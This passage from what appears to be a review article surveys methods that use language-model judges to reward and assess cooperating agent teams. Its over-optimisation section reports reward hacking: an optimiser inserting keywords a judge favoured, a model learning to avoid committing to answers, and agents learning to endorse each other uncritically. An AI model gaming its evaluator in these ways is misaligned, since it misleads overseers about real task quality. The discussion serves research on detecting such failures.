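The summary scores may still be useful despite the mismatch in the table. Averaged over seven models and three sets of tasks, ordinary teams answered 64.7% of questions correctly but scored 43.1% on their summaries. They identified the misled member 14.3% of the time, about as often as guessing would, since the teams had between five and eight members on average.

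Teams could succeed anyway because many questions didn't depend on the false facts. A team might wrongly believe that a patient takes a certain drug and still correctly diagnose a broken wrist. In the healthcare tasks, false facts appeared in 61% to 72% of the explanations for wrong answers, depending on the model, but in only 14% to 19% of those for right answers.

A false belief in a team's summary can do harm later. *Right Answers, Wrong States* took 100 healthcare cases in which the team had answered correctly but its summary contained misleading information. A model used each summary to write a broader plan covering the diagnosis, alternatives, immediate treatment and next steps. In 43% of cases, the plan was inconsistent with one based on the reliable record. Some of this could be ordinary variation between two generated plans, but in separate tests, directly corrupting or repairing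 the information also changed how often a model answered correctly.

A low score for a successful team may reflect a real problem that the measured outcome didn't capture. A researcher can check by giving successful teams more tasks that use the same shared information. If low-scoring teams do worse on those tasks than high-scoring ones, the judge's scores predicted a joint outcome that the first task didn't measure.

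## Ranking each agent's moves to train simulated teams

When a judge's scores are used to train a team, a single score for the whole group doesn't show how much each agent contributed. In *Speaking the Language of Teamwork*, Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025) address this credit-assignment problem with LLM-guided Credit Assignment (LCA), in which a language model judges one agent at a time.

The agents are small neural networks acting in simple simulated worlds, not language models. The judge labels a few thousand examples before the agents start training. Another small network learns to predict the judge's preference labels and supplies the rewards. Kwon and colleagues instead used GPT-3's yes-or-no answers directly as the reward.

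The extra step saves a lot of time and money. Su, Sun and Yu (2026), in *The End of Reward Engineering*, estimate that one GPT-4 call takes 1 to 10 seconds and costs 1 to 10 cents. For one task, LCA needed 4,400 labelled examples, whereas asking the judge about both agents at each of the 250,000 training steps would have taken 500,000 calls.

### From preferences to rewards

The method has six steps:

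1. Lin and colleagues let a team play until it finishes the task, and note the few states in which the environment gave a reward or penalty. Descriptions of these states tell the judge what the team has to do.
2. They sample pairs of consecutive states at random.
3. A program describes each pair from one agent's point of view, labelling that agent "ego" and the others "teammate".
4. The judge decides whether the ego's action helped the team. "Yes" counts as a preference for the later state, and "no" as a preference for the earlier one.
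5. A scoring network learns to give preferred states higher scores.
6. The agents train by reinforcement learning, and each one's reward is the change in its own score.

The preference label for agent *i* is

*y<sub>i</sub>* = *y<sub>i</sub>*(*o<sub>i</sub>*, *a<sub>i</sub>*, *o′<sub>i</sub>*)

where *o<sub>i</sub>* and *o′<sub>i</sub>* are the descriptions before and after the move, and *a<sub>i</sub>* is the agent's own action. The scoring network gives each description a score, *σ<sub>i</sub>*. The Bradley–Terry model, which is also common in preference learning for language models, turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

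P(*a* preferred to *b*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*σ<sub>i</sub>*(*a*) − *σ<sub>i</sub>*(*b*))))

Training minimises this loss, averaged over all the pairs:

loss = −[*c* × log P(*a* preferred to *b*) + (1 − *c*) × log P(*b* preferred to *a*)]

Here *c* is the share of the judge's answers that favour *a*. If the researchers ask only once, *c* is 0 or 1. Finally, the reward is

*r<sub>i</sub>* = *σ<sub>i</sub>*(*o′<sub>i</sub>*) − *σ<sub>i</sub>*(*o<sub>i</sub>*)

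except that an agent that stays still gets 0.

For a single pair, the loss is lowest when the gap between the scores is log(*c* / (1 − *c*)). If the judge picks the later state in three answers out of four, *c* is 0.75 and the gap is 1.10. If its answers split evenly, the gap and the reward are both zero. The method therefore gives little or no reward when the judge's answers are inconsistent. This idea comes from *Navigating Noisy Feedback* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2024), which applied it to single agents.

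### Ego and teammate

In the Two-Switch task, two agents must press two switches to unlock a door, and at least one of them must then reach a target in the next room. They can see each other but can't communicate. Suppose the green agent steps towards the left switch while the orange agent, which was next to the right switch, turns away. A judge could reasonably say that the team is now closer to its goal, or that it isn't.

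The table shows what might happen if the researchers asked about this step many times. The percentages are invented, and the rewards are calculated with the formula above.

| What the judge rates | Prefers the later state | Green's reward | Orange's reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The whole team | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Green as ego | 90% | +2.2 | – |
| Orange as ego | 10% | – | −2.2 |

When the judge rates the whole team, the good move and the bad move cancel out, and neither agent learns anything. If the judge chose "better", the orange agent would even get a reward for turning away. Asking about each agent separately gives clear answers, so each agent gets a useful signal.

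The scoring network needs the labels too. The agents in Two-Switch have interchangeable roles and share one network, so if it received the same description for both agents, it would give them the same reward.

This argument is convincing, but Lin and colleagues didn't test it directly. None of their comparisons uses the same method with rankings of the whole team, so it is unclear how much of LCA's success comes from the encoding.

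The encoding also doesn't fully separate the agents' credit. An agent's score depends on where its teammates are, so its reward can change because a teammate moved. In one episode of another task, the green agent lost reward at two steps when its teammate made progress and it did nothing notable itself. Lin and colleagues see this as useful pressure on lazy agents, but if the green agent had no better move, it was penalized for its teammate's progress.

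The prompts also contain a good deal of strategy. The Two-Switch prompt instructs the judge to assume that the teammate will take the best action for the team. This should stop the agents from endlessly changing targets in response to each other or learning to cover for an idle partner. But because the judge rates each move as if the teammate were ideal, an agent may get no credit for sensibly making up for a real teammate's mistake.

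In Victim-Rubble, the green agent heals victims and the orange agent clears rubble. The prompt lists which pieces of rubble block the only route to a victim and states that the green agent should treat reachable victims first, so the judge only has to apply a given plan.

### Faster learning, within a short budget

In the third task, Pistonball, five pistons move up and down to roll a ball to the left. Lin and colleagues compared three language-model judges and a ranking rule written by people. They published the results as learning curves averaged over three runs. In the table, "optimal" means the team reached the best possible return, or total reward, within the training budget.

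| Judge | Two-Switch | Victim-Rubble | Pistonball |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hand-written rule | Optimal | Optimal | Optimal |
| GPT-4o | Optimal | Optimal | Slower, some useful policies |
| Llama 3.1 70B, compressed | Slower | Optimal | Optimal |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Failed | Optimal | Optimal |

The optimal return was 5 in Two-Switch and 7 in Victim-Rubble, each minus a similar time penalty. A program computed these returns from events in the game, so the judge couldn't inflate them. But in these two tasks the returns include points for individual acts, such as pressing a switch, so they don't measure only the joint outcome.

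The baselines were MAPPO, a standard algorithm for training teams, and VDN and QMIX, which learn to divide the team's expected reward among its members. Lin and colleagues ran MAPPO with the team reward alone and, where possible, with simple individual rewards added. All the baselines learned more slowly than LCA with a good judge.

However, training lasted only 250,000 steps in Two-Switch, 210,000 in Victim-Rubble and 18,000 in Pistonball. Lin and colleagues say that VDN and QMIX began to learn much faster after a few hundred thousand steps, when LCA's training had ended. The results therefore show that LCA learns quickly, but they don't show that it produces better teams in the end. The baselines also had to discover the strategy that LCA's prompts supplied.

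No language model was the best judge in every task. Llama 3.1 8B's rewards failed completely in Two-Switch but beat GPT-4o's in Pistonball. Lin and colleagues attribute the Pistonball result to GPT-4o's difficulty with the physics. In Victim-Rubble, the hand-written rule always had the orange agent clear blocking rubble first, even when harmless rubble was right next to the agent and clearing it immediately would have saved a trip. Teams trained on this rule learned slightly more slowly than those trained on GPT-4o's rankings.

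### How much a wrong judge hurts

Lin and colleagues measured how often language models ranked states wrongly in their earlier single-agent study, but not in these team tasks. In the earlier study, an agent had to reach a target in a grid with zero, one or two locked doors. Each table cell gives the judge's accuracy on 1,000 pairs of states, then the accuracy of the scoring network trained on that judge's rankings.

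| Locked doors | Llama 3 8B | Mixtral | Llama 3 70B | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 69% / 77% | 76% / 89% | 93% / 98% | 100% / 100% |
| One | 54% / 55% | 65% / 74% | 89% / 97% | 98% / 98% |
| Two | 58% / 66% | 60% / 66% | 90% / 96% | 99% / 99% |

The scoring network was usually more accurate than the judge it learned from, probably because it pools rankings of similar states and some of the errors cancel. But with one ranking per pair, agents trained on the preferences of the weakest judges, Llama 3 8B and Mixtral, still failed in both tasks with locked doors.

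Ranking each pair several times can help when the judge is unreliable. In the team study, Lin and colleagues imitated such a judge by randomly flipping some of the hand-written rule's rankings. With four rankings per pair, each 80% accurate, teams in Two-Switch reached the optimal return. At 70% accuracy, training with one ranking per pair produced no useful policies, while training with four produced some.

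If four answers are independent and each has a 70% chance of being right, the majority is right 65% of the time and wrong 8% of the time, and the answers tie 26% of the time. Ties produce no reward, so asking four times instead of once cuts the chance of a misleading reward from 30% to 8%.

Repeated questioning depends on the judge's errors being independent. A judge that misunderstands the task will give the same wrong answer each time, and the method will treat its consistency as confidence. Real judges evidently make both kinds of error. Asking the compressed Llama 3.1 70B twice instead of once raised the teams trained on its rankings to the optimal return in Two-Switch, so at least some of its errors were random. But the artificial tests used random flips, which make repeated questioning look more effective than it would be against a consistent mistake.

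In *MARS-RA*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured both a judge's accuracy and the resulting team's success. Their judge compares agents instead of states. During training, it receives the camera images of two simulated robots and picks the one contributing more to the team, or calls a tie. It makes each comparison twice, swapping the order of the robots to reduce any preference for the first image. A Bradley–Terry model then turns the comparisons into a contribution score for each robot.

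The table shows how often the judge's comparisons matched a detailed reward function, which Wang and colleagues wrote using information hidden from the judge. Random guessing among the three answers would match 33% of the time.

| Judge | Two robots pass a gate | Three robots herd sheep | Four robots collect balls | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | 65% | 83% | 68% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63% | 77% | 70% | 70% |
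| Qwen3-VL 8B | 48% | 62% | 46% | 52% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 42% | 54% | 40% | 45% |
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 37% | 49% | 42% | 43% |

Teams trained with more accurate judges succeeded more often, and extra comparisons helped the weaker judges most. This is fairly direct evidence of outcome validity, although it covers only five judges and accuracy was measured against a hand-made proxy. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, the final teams succeeded 52%, 68% and 46% of the time in the three tasks. Teams trained with the same algorithm but no judge succeeded 2%, 6% and 3% of the time, so a judge can evidently be very useful even if it gets three comparisons in ten wrong.

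Most of the judges' errors came when every robot in the comparison was facing a wall, so the images held almost no evidence. More comparisons can't make up for that missing evidence. Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, their scores approach the judge's own settled preferences as the number of comparisons grows, which removes noise but leaves any bias in those preferences.

### What potential-based shaping guarantees

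Extra rewards meant to guide a learner can backfire. Su and colleagues give the example of robots that should assemble furniture but learn to pick up and drop the same screw over and over, because each pick-up earns points. *Potential-based reward shaping* is a way to add guidance without creating such loopholes. The designer gives every state a potential, Φ, and adds this reward for moving from state *s* to state *s′*:

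F = γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

The discount factor γ, often 0.99, sets how much a reward one step later counts compared with the same reward now. Picking up the screw may raise the potential, but dropping it lowers the potential again, so the robot gains nothing by repeating the cycle.

The same cancellation happens over a whole episode. If the potential is zero in the final state, the discounted extra rewards add up to

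F<sub>0</sub> + γF<sub>1</sub> + γ²F<sub>2</sub> + … = −Φ(*s*<sub>0</sub>)

The total depends only on the starting state, which the agent doesn't control, so every policy gains or loses the same amount. The best policy remains the best however bad the potentials are. Ng and colleagues proved this for a single learner in 1999. According to *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2011 that, with several learners, shaping leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged. These are sets of policies in which no agent can do better by changing its own policy alone. This holds even if each agent has its own potential, according to *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014).

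LCA's reward looks much like F, with the judge-trained score *σ* in place of Φ, but it doesn't meet the conditions of these theorems:

- **The team's own reward:** The theorems cover rewards added to the environment's reward. LCA's formula contains only the judge-based reward, which appears to replace the team reward.
- **The discount factor:** LCA's formula leaves out γ. In the single-agent version, the learner used a γ of 0.99.
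- **The final state:** LCA's formula doesn't set the score to zero at the end of the episode.
- **Standing still:** An agent that stays still gets 0 even if its score changes because a teammate moved.

The missing team reward matters most. Without it, if LCA met all the other conditions, every policy would earn the same total and the agents would have nothing to learn. The method works because it departs from those other conditions. Setting aside discounting and the rule about standing still, an agent's total reward is its final score minus its starting score, so it learns to end up in states that the judge prefers. If the judge prefers the wrong states, the best policy changes too. Lin and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They carry over a different property from their earlier work, which is that inconsistent rankings push rewards towards zero.

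The missing γ may not matter much by itself. *SAT-MARL* (2020) set γ to 1 in the shaping formula and to 0.95 in most of its learning algorithms, and its results suggested that the mismatch made little difference in practice.

The exception for standing still could reopen the screw loophole. Suppose the green agent's score falls whenever its teammate steps away from a switch and rises whenever the teammate returns. The green agent could avoid each loss by standing still as the teammate leaves, then collect each gain by turning on the spot as the teammate returns. Lin and colleagues report no such behaviour, but it is no longer ruled out by gains and losses cancelling.

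*MARS-RA* follows the theory much more closely. Wang and colleagues keep the environment's reward, include γ and set the final potential to zero. Their potentials change during training, but a later extension of the theorems allows this.

### The same equilibria, a different result

Even when the conditions hold, the theorem guarantees only that shaping preserves the game's equilibria, not which one the agents will reach. In Stag Hunt, "both stag" and "both hare" are both equilibria, but "both hare" gives the pair half as much. Suppose the hunters must walk to their prey, and a judge gives high scores to positions near the hares. Potential-based shaping would leave both equilibria in place, but the early rewards could draw both hunters towards the hares. Once there, neither would gain by switching alone, so a bad judge could halve the pair's payoff even though the theorem holds.

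*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the theorem also doesn't cover how quickly agents learn, which leaves open whether shaping helps or hurts within a limited training time. The effect can be large. When Wang and colleagues multiplied the shaping reward by 5 instead of 0.5, success fell from 53% to 40% at the gate, from 66% to 51% with the sheep and from 47% to 39% with the balls, although in theory neither weight changes the equilibria.

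They also tested the method from *Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which has its own proof that the equilibria stay the same. It succeeded less than half the time in each of the three tasks.

### Asking the model for a program

A language model can write the code that computes the rewards, instead of judging behaviour itself. People can read and test the program, and it gives the same result for the same input, but someone still has to decide whether the program is good.

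Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, choose reward programs by how well the teams trained with them perform. For each of four Overcooked kitchens, an unnamed language model writes four programs. Automatic checks reject programs that crash or give unbounded rewards. Each remaining program is used to train a new team from scratch, with its rewards added to the normal 20 points per soup. The best program is the one whose team scores the most from soups alone. The model is given the results and writes four more programs, and the best program from both rounds is the final choice.

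The model also receives measurements of how strongly the agents' actions depend on each other, how closely their extra rewards move together, and how evenly the program shares those rewards between them. These measurements help the model write the next programs, but they don't affect which program wins, so a program can't win by making the agents look cooperative unless they also deliver more soup.

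| Kitchen | Normal reward only | Best of first four programs | Best of second four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cramped Room | 148 | 180 | 188 |
| Forced Coordination | 32 | 55 | 103 |
| Coordination Ring | 13 | 102 | 153 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 231 | 322 | 381 |

The numbers are average points per game from soups. Urgun and Gungor also report that deliveries in Coordination Ring rose nearly 12-fold, from 0.15 to 7.65, but those two figures give a 51-fold increase. The 12-fold figure is probably right and 0.15 a misprint for 0.65, since the baseline's 13 points equal 0.65 deliveries at 20 points per soup.

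Picking the best of several trained teams makes the gains look somewhat larger than they are, because the best team's score is partly luck. The published spread is measured across different games, not repeated training runs, so it doesn't show how large this effect is. Luck is unlikely to explain a rise from 13 to 153, but it could account for much of the difference between 180 and 188.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *QLLM*, use a language model's opinion to make the choice instead. In QLLM, each agent *i* estimates the value of its own actions, *Q<sub>i</sub>*, and a function combines these estimates into a value for the team:

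team value = *w*<sub>1</sub>(*s*)*Q*<sub>1</sub> + … + *w<sub>n</sub>*(*s*)*Q<sub>n</sub>* + *b*(*s*)

Training compares the team value with the rewards the team receives and corrects the agents' estimates. An agent with a larger weight, *w<sub>i</sub>*, gets a larger correction, so the weights determine each agent's share of the credit. QMIX learns such a function during training, whereas in QLLM a language model (mainly DeepSeek-R1) writes the function in advance and it never changes.

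One model writes several candidate functions, and a program runs each once to catch errors. A second model then reads the candidates and picks the one that seems to fit the task best. The first model uses that choice as a reference for the next round. No team plays a game during selection, so a function that reads well but assigns credit badly could be picked. The team's real reward is used only later, when the agents train.

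Li and colleagues publish a function that the second model accepted for a football game. It gives extra weight to the player with the ball near the goal. If the ball is 0.3 units from the goal and the other three players are each 0.5 units from it, the ball carrier gets about 99.5% of the weight and each teammate gets less than 0.2%. A teammate whose run drew a defender away would get almost no credit at that moment. QLLM still outperformed the baselines in this game, as it did in Li and colleagues' other tests, so the function was useful. But they didn't select it by results, so a rejected candidate might have done better.

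The table compares the four team methods.

| Method | What the language model produces | What chooses among candidates | Team reward used in training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LCA | Preferences between states | No candidates | Apparently not |
| *MARS-RA* | Comparisons between agents | No candidates | Yes |
| Urgun and Gungor | Reward programs | The trained team's return | Yes |
| QLLM | Credit functions | Another language model | Yes |

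Choosing reward functions by their training results is especially valuable because the functions can vary so much. Su and colleagues warn that an instruction such as "agents should cooperate" can lead different models, or the same model with a different prompt, to write very different reward functions. Training a team shows which of them work, but every candidate needs its own training run. A method called CARD uses much less computation by having a language model judge examples of behaviour instead of retraining after every change to the reward, but the choice of reward then depends on the judge's accuracy again.

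## Using a judge to improve teams of language models

Developers can use a judge to improve a team of language models without training the models, by revising their prompts, their roles and how they pass work to one another. Mimosa, Legrand and colleagues' scientific computing system, takes this approach.

### How Mimosa revises a team

Mimosa describes each team as a *workflow*, which lists the agents, gives each one a prompt and some tools, and specifies who passes output to whom. One agent might clean a dataset, for example, and hand it to another that fits a statistical model. The procedure has five steps:

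1. Claude Opus 4.5 reads the task and writes a workflow.
2. The agents carry out the workflow by writing and running code.
3. A judge, also Claude Opus 4.5, reads the trace and the workflow's code, then scores the run and cites evidence for its scores.
4. Opus reads this feedback and makes one change to the best workflow so far. It can rewrite a prompt, add or remove an agent, or redirect the flow of information.
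5. The team runs the new workflow and the judge scores it. Mimosa keeps the change only if the score beats the previous best.

The loop stops after ten iterations, or earlier if the score reaches 0.9. The score is an average of four ratings, each from 0 to 1:

score = (goal alignment + collaboration + output quality + plausibility) / 4

Collaboration here means only that the agents passed data correctly and handled failures gracefully, which is narrower than its meaning in *MultiAgentBench*'s five-point ratings. When the judge doesn't have the correct answer, it is supposed to rate plausibility instead of correctness. But the published prompt includes a fourth rating only when it also supplies the correct answer, so it is unclear whether plausibility counted in the tests.

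Legrand and colleagues tested Mimosa on the 102 tasks of ScienceAgentBench, which come from published research in fields such as bioinformatics and psychology. The benchmark's own programs compared each team's output with reference results, without using the judge's scores. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

| Model running the agents | One agent | Team, no revision | Team, with revision |
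| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.2 | 32.4 | 43.1 |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 | 18.6 | 21.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.8 | 31.3 | 30.3 |

With revision, the DeepSeek team solved eleven more tasks, the GPT-4o team solved three more and the Claude Haiku team solved one fewer. Legrand and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so even the gain of eleven could be partly luck. Revision was also expensive. A single DeepSeek agent solved 38.2% of the tasks at 5 cents each, while the revised team cost $1.70 per task.

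The judge's scores rose more consistently. Averaged over all three models, they increased at each iteration up to the eighth, and the first average decrease came at the tenth. Some of this rise would occur even if the revisions achieved nothing, because a workflow is revised again only if its last score was below 0.9. The workflows still being revised therefore include some that the judge happened to score too low, and their next scores will tend to be higher.

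### Why the success rate doesn't validate the collaboration score

Legrand and colleagues didn't measure how closely the judge's scores track success on individual tasks, leaving this to future work. They describe the judge as accurate enough to guide the revisions and cite the higher success rates as indirect evidence. They are right that a poor judge would make the search less efficient but wouldn't invalidate the success rates, because a program determines whether each task succeeds.

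The indirect evidence is weak for the judge's overall score and weaker for its collaboration rating, because the ratings for goal alignment and output quality could by themselves explain any rise in the success rate. Suppose a workflow gets 0.6 for goal alignment, 0.9 for collaboration and 0.6 for output quality, and a revised version gets 0.8, 0.5 and 0.7. The averages are 0.70 and 0.67, so Mimosa would reject the revision even though the judge rated it closer to the goal. If goal alignment predicts success and collaboration doesn't, including collaboration makes this choice worse. The success rate could still rise overall, because the other two ratings would usually favor the better workflow.

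The revisions could also help even if the judge's scores were uninformative. The judge's written feedback can include error messages, which Opus could use to fix a missing file or a faulty prompt regardless of the score. The loop also makes up to ten attempts at each task, so even a simple rule that rejected crashed runs might improve on a single attempt.

One way to test whether the collaboration rating helps is to run the loop again without it, or with a random number in its place. An option that takes less compute is to run the benchmark's programs on every attempt, not just the final one, and calculate an AUC for each of the judge's ratings.

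Another concern is that Opus both writes and judges the workflows, so it may prefer designs that resemble its own. Legrand and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing different models in the two roles.

### Training a team on comparisons

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning*, changed the models themselves. In their method, a team and a *comparator* attempt the same task, and an annotator, which can be a person or a language model, judges which solution is better. The comparator, which can be an earlier version of the team or a different model, only supplies the rival solution.

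One way to use these comparisons is to train a reward model, which learns from preferences to score solutions, as LCA's scoring network does. The team then trains by reinforcement learning. It makes four attempts at a task, and training reinforces the attempts with above-average predicted scores. A penalty discourages large departures from the models' original behaviour.

The other way is *direct preference optimisation*, which skips the reward model and adjusts the team until the preferred solutions become more likely and the rejected ones less likely. For a preferred solution *w* and a rejected solution *l*, the loss is

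loss = −log *σ*(η × [log(π(*w*) / π<sub>0</sub>(*w*)) − log(π(*l*) / π<sub>0</sub>(*l*))])

where π is the probability that the current team would produce the solution, π<sub>0</sub> is the same probability for the original team, and *σ*(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>). Liu and colleagues set η to 0.1. Before training, the two probabilities are equal and the loss is 0.69. If *w* becomes twice as likely and *l* half as likely, it falls to 0.63.

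Neither method solves credit assignment, because the annotator compares whole solutions. In the coding task, teams trained on comparisons collected in advance got stuck with one agent doing everything and the other idle, no matter how many comparisons they had.

### Results against fixed rewards

Liu and colleagues trained pairs of small Qwen models on four tasks:

- **Summaries:** one agent writes a short summary of a Reddit post and the other a detailed one.
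- **Coding:** one agent writes a helper function and the other writes a main function that should use it.
- **Function calls:** the agents divide up the software calls that a request requires.
- **Travel:** one agent plans transport and accommodation, and the other plans meals and attractions.

In the table, the agents work separately and can't communicate. Summaries are scored out of 100. The other columns give the percentages of tests passed, requests handled correctly, and itineraries that made practical sense. MAGRPO and CoLLM-CC are reinforcement-learning algorithms that train on fixed rewards calculated by a program.

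| Training | Summaries | Coding | Function calls | Travel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 22.9 | 50.0 | 12.8 | 66.2 |
| Fixed rewards, MAGRPO | 93.5 | 71.3 | 43.8 | 76.2 |
| Fixed rewards, CoLLM-CC | 95.2 | 75.2 | 53.4 | 84.3 |
| Comparisons, reward model | 86.3 | 61.0 | 22.7 | 70.5 |
| Comparisons, direct optimisation | 92.9 | 58.8 | 15.6 | 41.5 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that learning from comparisons comes close to training on fixed rewards, citing a difference of less than 1% from MAGRPO on summaries and travel. But their travel figure, 76.4%, comes from a centralised version in which one larger model sees everything and writes both agents' parts. With separate agents, learning from comparisons did clearly worse on coding and function calls, and direct optimisation left the travel team much worse than it was before training. The tests included only 16 coding problems and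 22 trips, so small differences are weak evidence.

A program made every comparison in these experiments using exact scores, so the results don't show how well a person or a language model would do as the annotator. Liu and colleagues also used the exact scores to choose which comparisons to train on. Out of every twenty, they kept the four whose winning solutions scored highest. An annotator who only picks the better solution in each comparison can't rank the winners this way. Teams trained on comparisons made by a person or a language model would probably do worse than the table suggests.

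The summary score is also a doubtful measure of success. It depends on the relative length of the two summaries, how much vocabulary they share, how many new words the longer one adds and whether they contain transition words, so two summaries could get full marks while misreporting the post.

The coding results allow a rare comparison between cooperation and outcome, both measured by a program. Liu and colleagues report how often the main function made valid use of its partner's helper. Across the twelve team methods they tested, the rank correlation between this rate and the share of tests passed is 0.83 (calculated here from the published averages). The correlation is partly automatic, since code that fails to run can't make valid use of the helper or pass tests. The relationship is weaker among the better teams. The team with the highest rate of helper use, 46.8%, passed 64.4% of tests,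 while CoLLM-CC's team passed 75.2% with a rate of 39.7%.

### Sensitivity to the comparator, the data and the algorithm

A stronger comparator often made the team worse. When the comparator was four times larger than the agents instead of the same size, the score on summaries fell from 86.3 to 66.5 with the reward model and from 92.9 to 71.8 with direct optimisation. Liu and colleagues suggest that small agents can't reproduce what a larger model does, so they learn little from its solutions. But with the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the comparator, scores with direct optimisation rose on the other three tasks, including from 58.8% to 65.7% on coding.

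The worst results came from comparators that had information the agents lacked. Separate agents that learned from comparisons with a centralised model passed 20.3% of coding tests after training with the reward model and 16.5% after direct optimisation, down from 50.0% before training.

The results also depended on which behaviour the comparisons covered, because comparisons collected before training contain few examples of good cooperation. On function calls, teams were correct 12.8% of the time before training. After training on 80 such comparisons, they were correct 7.5% of the time with the reward model and 3.1% with direct optimisation. When Liu and colleagues instead collected 80 comparisons over four rounds, as the team improved, the figures were 14.8% and 15.3%.

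The choice of algorithm had the largest effect. CoLLM-CC was the best method on travel with fixed rewards, at 84.3%, but fell to 37.5% when it learned from the reward model. It trains an extra network, called a critic, to predict future rewards, and errors in the reward model probably compound as the critic learns from them. MAGRPO has no critic and fell only from 76.2% to 70.5%. An algorithm's results with fixed rewards therefore poorly predict its results with a judge.

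### When the score rises and the outcome doesn't

*Over-optimisation* happens when training raises a judge's score while the true outcome stalls or falls. Early in training, the easiest way to raise the score is often to do the task better. Once those improvements run out, further gains are more likely to come from exploiting the judge's errors. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the gap between score and outcome grows predictably with the strength of optimisation. It also reports similar declines under direct preference optimisation, so doing without a reward model doesn't avoid the problem.

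A system like Mimosa can over-optimise the judge's score without any training. Suppose ten workflows are equally good and the judge's scores vary randomly around 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the ten scores will average about 0.85, although the chosen workflow is no better than the rest. Systematic errors by the judge can make the choice worse than random. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) treats changing a model's weights, selecting among outputs and revising prompts as three ways to exploit the same faulty score.

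*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an optimiser that was revising an agent's instructions. It detected that the judge favoured certain keywords, so it made the agent open every explanation with a standard passage full of them. The judge's score rose, but the agent was no more precise at finding defects.

A plausibility rating could be especially easy to exploit. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) warns that a model trained against a judge that has no reference answer can learn to make wrong answers more convincing.

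Neither Mimosa nor the preference-learning study shows whether over-optimisation occurred. Legrand and colleagues plot the judge's score over successive revisions, but not task success. Liu and colleagues plot their teams' results during training without the learned reward model's scores. In their travel task, direct optimisation collapsed late in training, which fits over-optimisation but could also be ordinary instability.

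*Better Call Reward* (2026) measured both reward and accuracy for a single model answering legal questions. Between training steps 15 and 45, the reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50.0% to 33.3%. The model had learned to avoid committing to an answer.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) has the clearest curves from multi-agent training. The researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge, and used the true answers only for evaluation. When the model trained alone, the reward from the judge rose, while accuracy improved at first and then declined. The judge's verdicts also became steadily less correlated with the true answers.

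Kenton and colleagues then added a critic, played by the same model, that received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. The judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer, and accuracy held near its peak.

| Training | Peak accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Judge's reward, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge's reward, with critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Some of the extra stability may come from slower training, because the debate runs used a learning rate four times lower and only half of each batch trained the problem-solver. The critic could also exploit the judge. In early experiments, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time until Kenton and colleagues limited their length.

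These agents were rivals, and the judge assessed whether an answer was correct, not how well the agents cooperated. The agents in *CoMAS* (2025) are closer to a team, because they propose solutions and reward one another. In one variant, agents earned more when others supported their solutions, and evaluators earned more when they agreed with each other. The average reward rose from about 0.8 towards the maximum of 1.0 as the agents learned to endorse everything, yet the trained agents did worse than the untrained model. In the full method, which gave proposers and evaluators opposing incentives, rewards stayed around 0.5.

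No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to plot a judge's rating of cooperation alongside the true outcome while a cooperating team trains. The risk for such teams is therefore inferred from related cases, though *CoMAS* makes the inference strong. Mutual approval is easy to produce, and a judge could easily mistake it for cooperation.

### Measuring over-optimisation in a team

The check needs tasks whose outcome a program can measure, and training must not use that outcome. Researchers would save a copy of the team at regular intervals, run every copy on the same new tasks, and plot the judge's average score and the success rate on one graph. If both rise, the judge is still useful. If the score keeps rising after success levels off or starts to fall, the team is over-optimising.

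Two further curves would help explain the result. The judge's AUC at each interval would show whether it was getting worse at telling good runs from bad ones. The performance of a second team trained on the true outcome would show whether there was room to improve, as in the studies by Kenton and colleagues and by Wang.

The new tasks must also be new to the judge. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, researchers tuned a judge's prompt until it matched human labels 80% of the time on 15 sets of files, but it matched only 51.9% of the time on the full collection of 54 code repositories. They also happened to discover some cheating, because several runs passed a test case that was impossible to pass honestly. Deliberately including such a case would take little extra work.

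For open-ended work with no known outcome, a second scoring model that plays no part in training can serve as a substitute. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes graphs in which the gap between the two models' scores measures over-optimisation. This method can miss errors that both models share. It is probably safer to run the check on similar tasks with known answers and stop training on the open-ended tasks at about the point where success on the similar ones stopped rising, although performance on the two kinds of task may not peak at the same time.

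## Predicting team performance from behaviour in economic games

A judge can rate cooperation only after a team has done some work, but a developer choosing among dozens of models would rather know in advance which ones will work well together. The developer could have copies of each model play short economic games and use their choices to predict how a team of copies will perform. A program records the choices, so no judge has to rate them.

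*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) tests whether behaviour in economic games predicts team performance. It covers 41 open-weight models (models that anyone can download), the largest with 70 billion parameters. Each model played six games, and then teams of its copies analysed data and wrote scientific reports.

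### Two of the six games

Unlike the two-player games that GPT-3 labelled, these normally have ten players in two groups of five. In Weakest-Link, each player chooses an effort from 0 to 10:

payoff = 2 × lowest effort among all ten players − own effort

| Choices | Payoffs |
| --- | --- |
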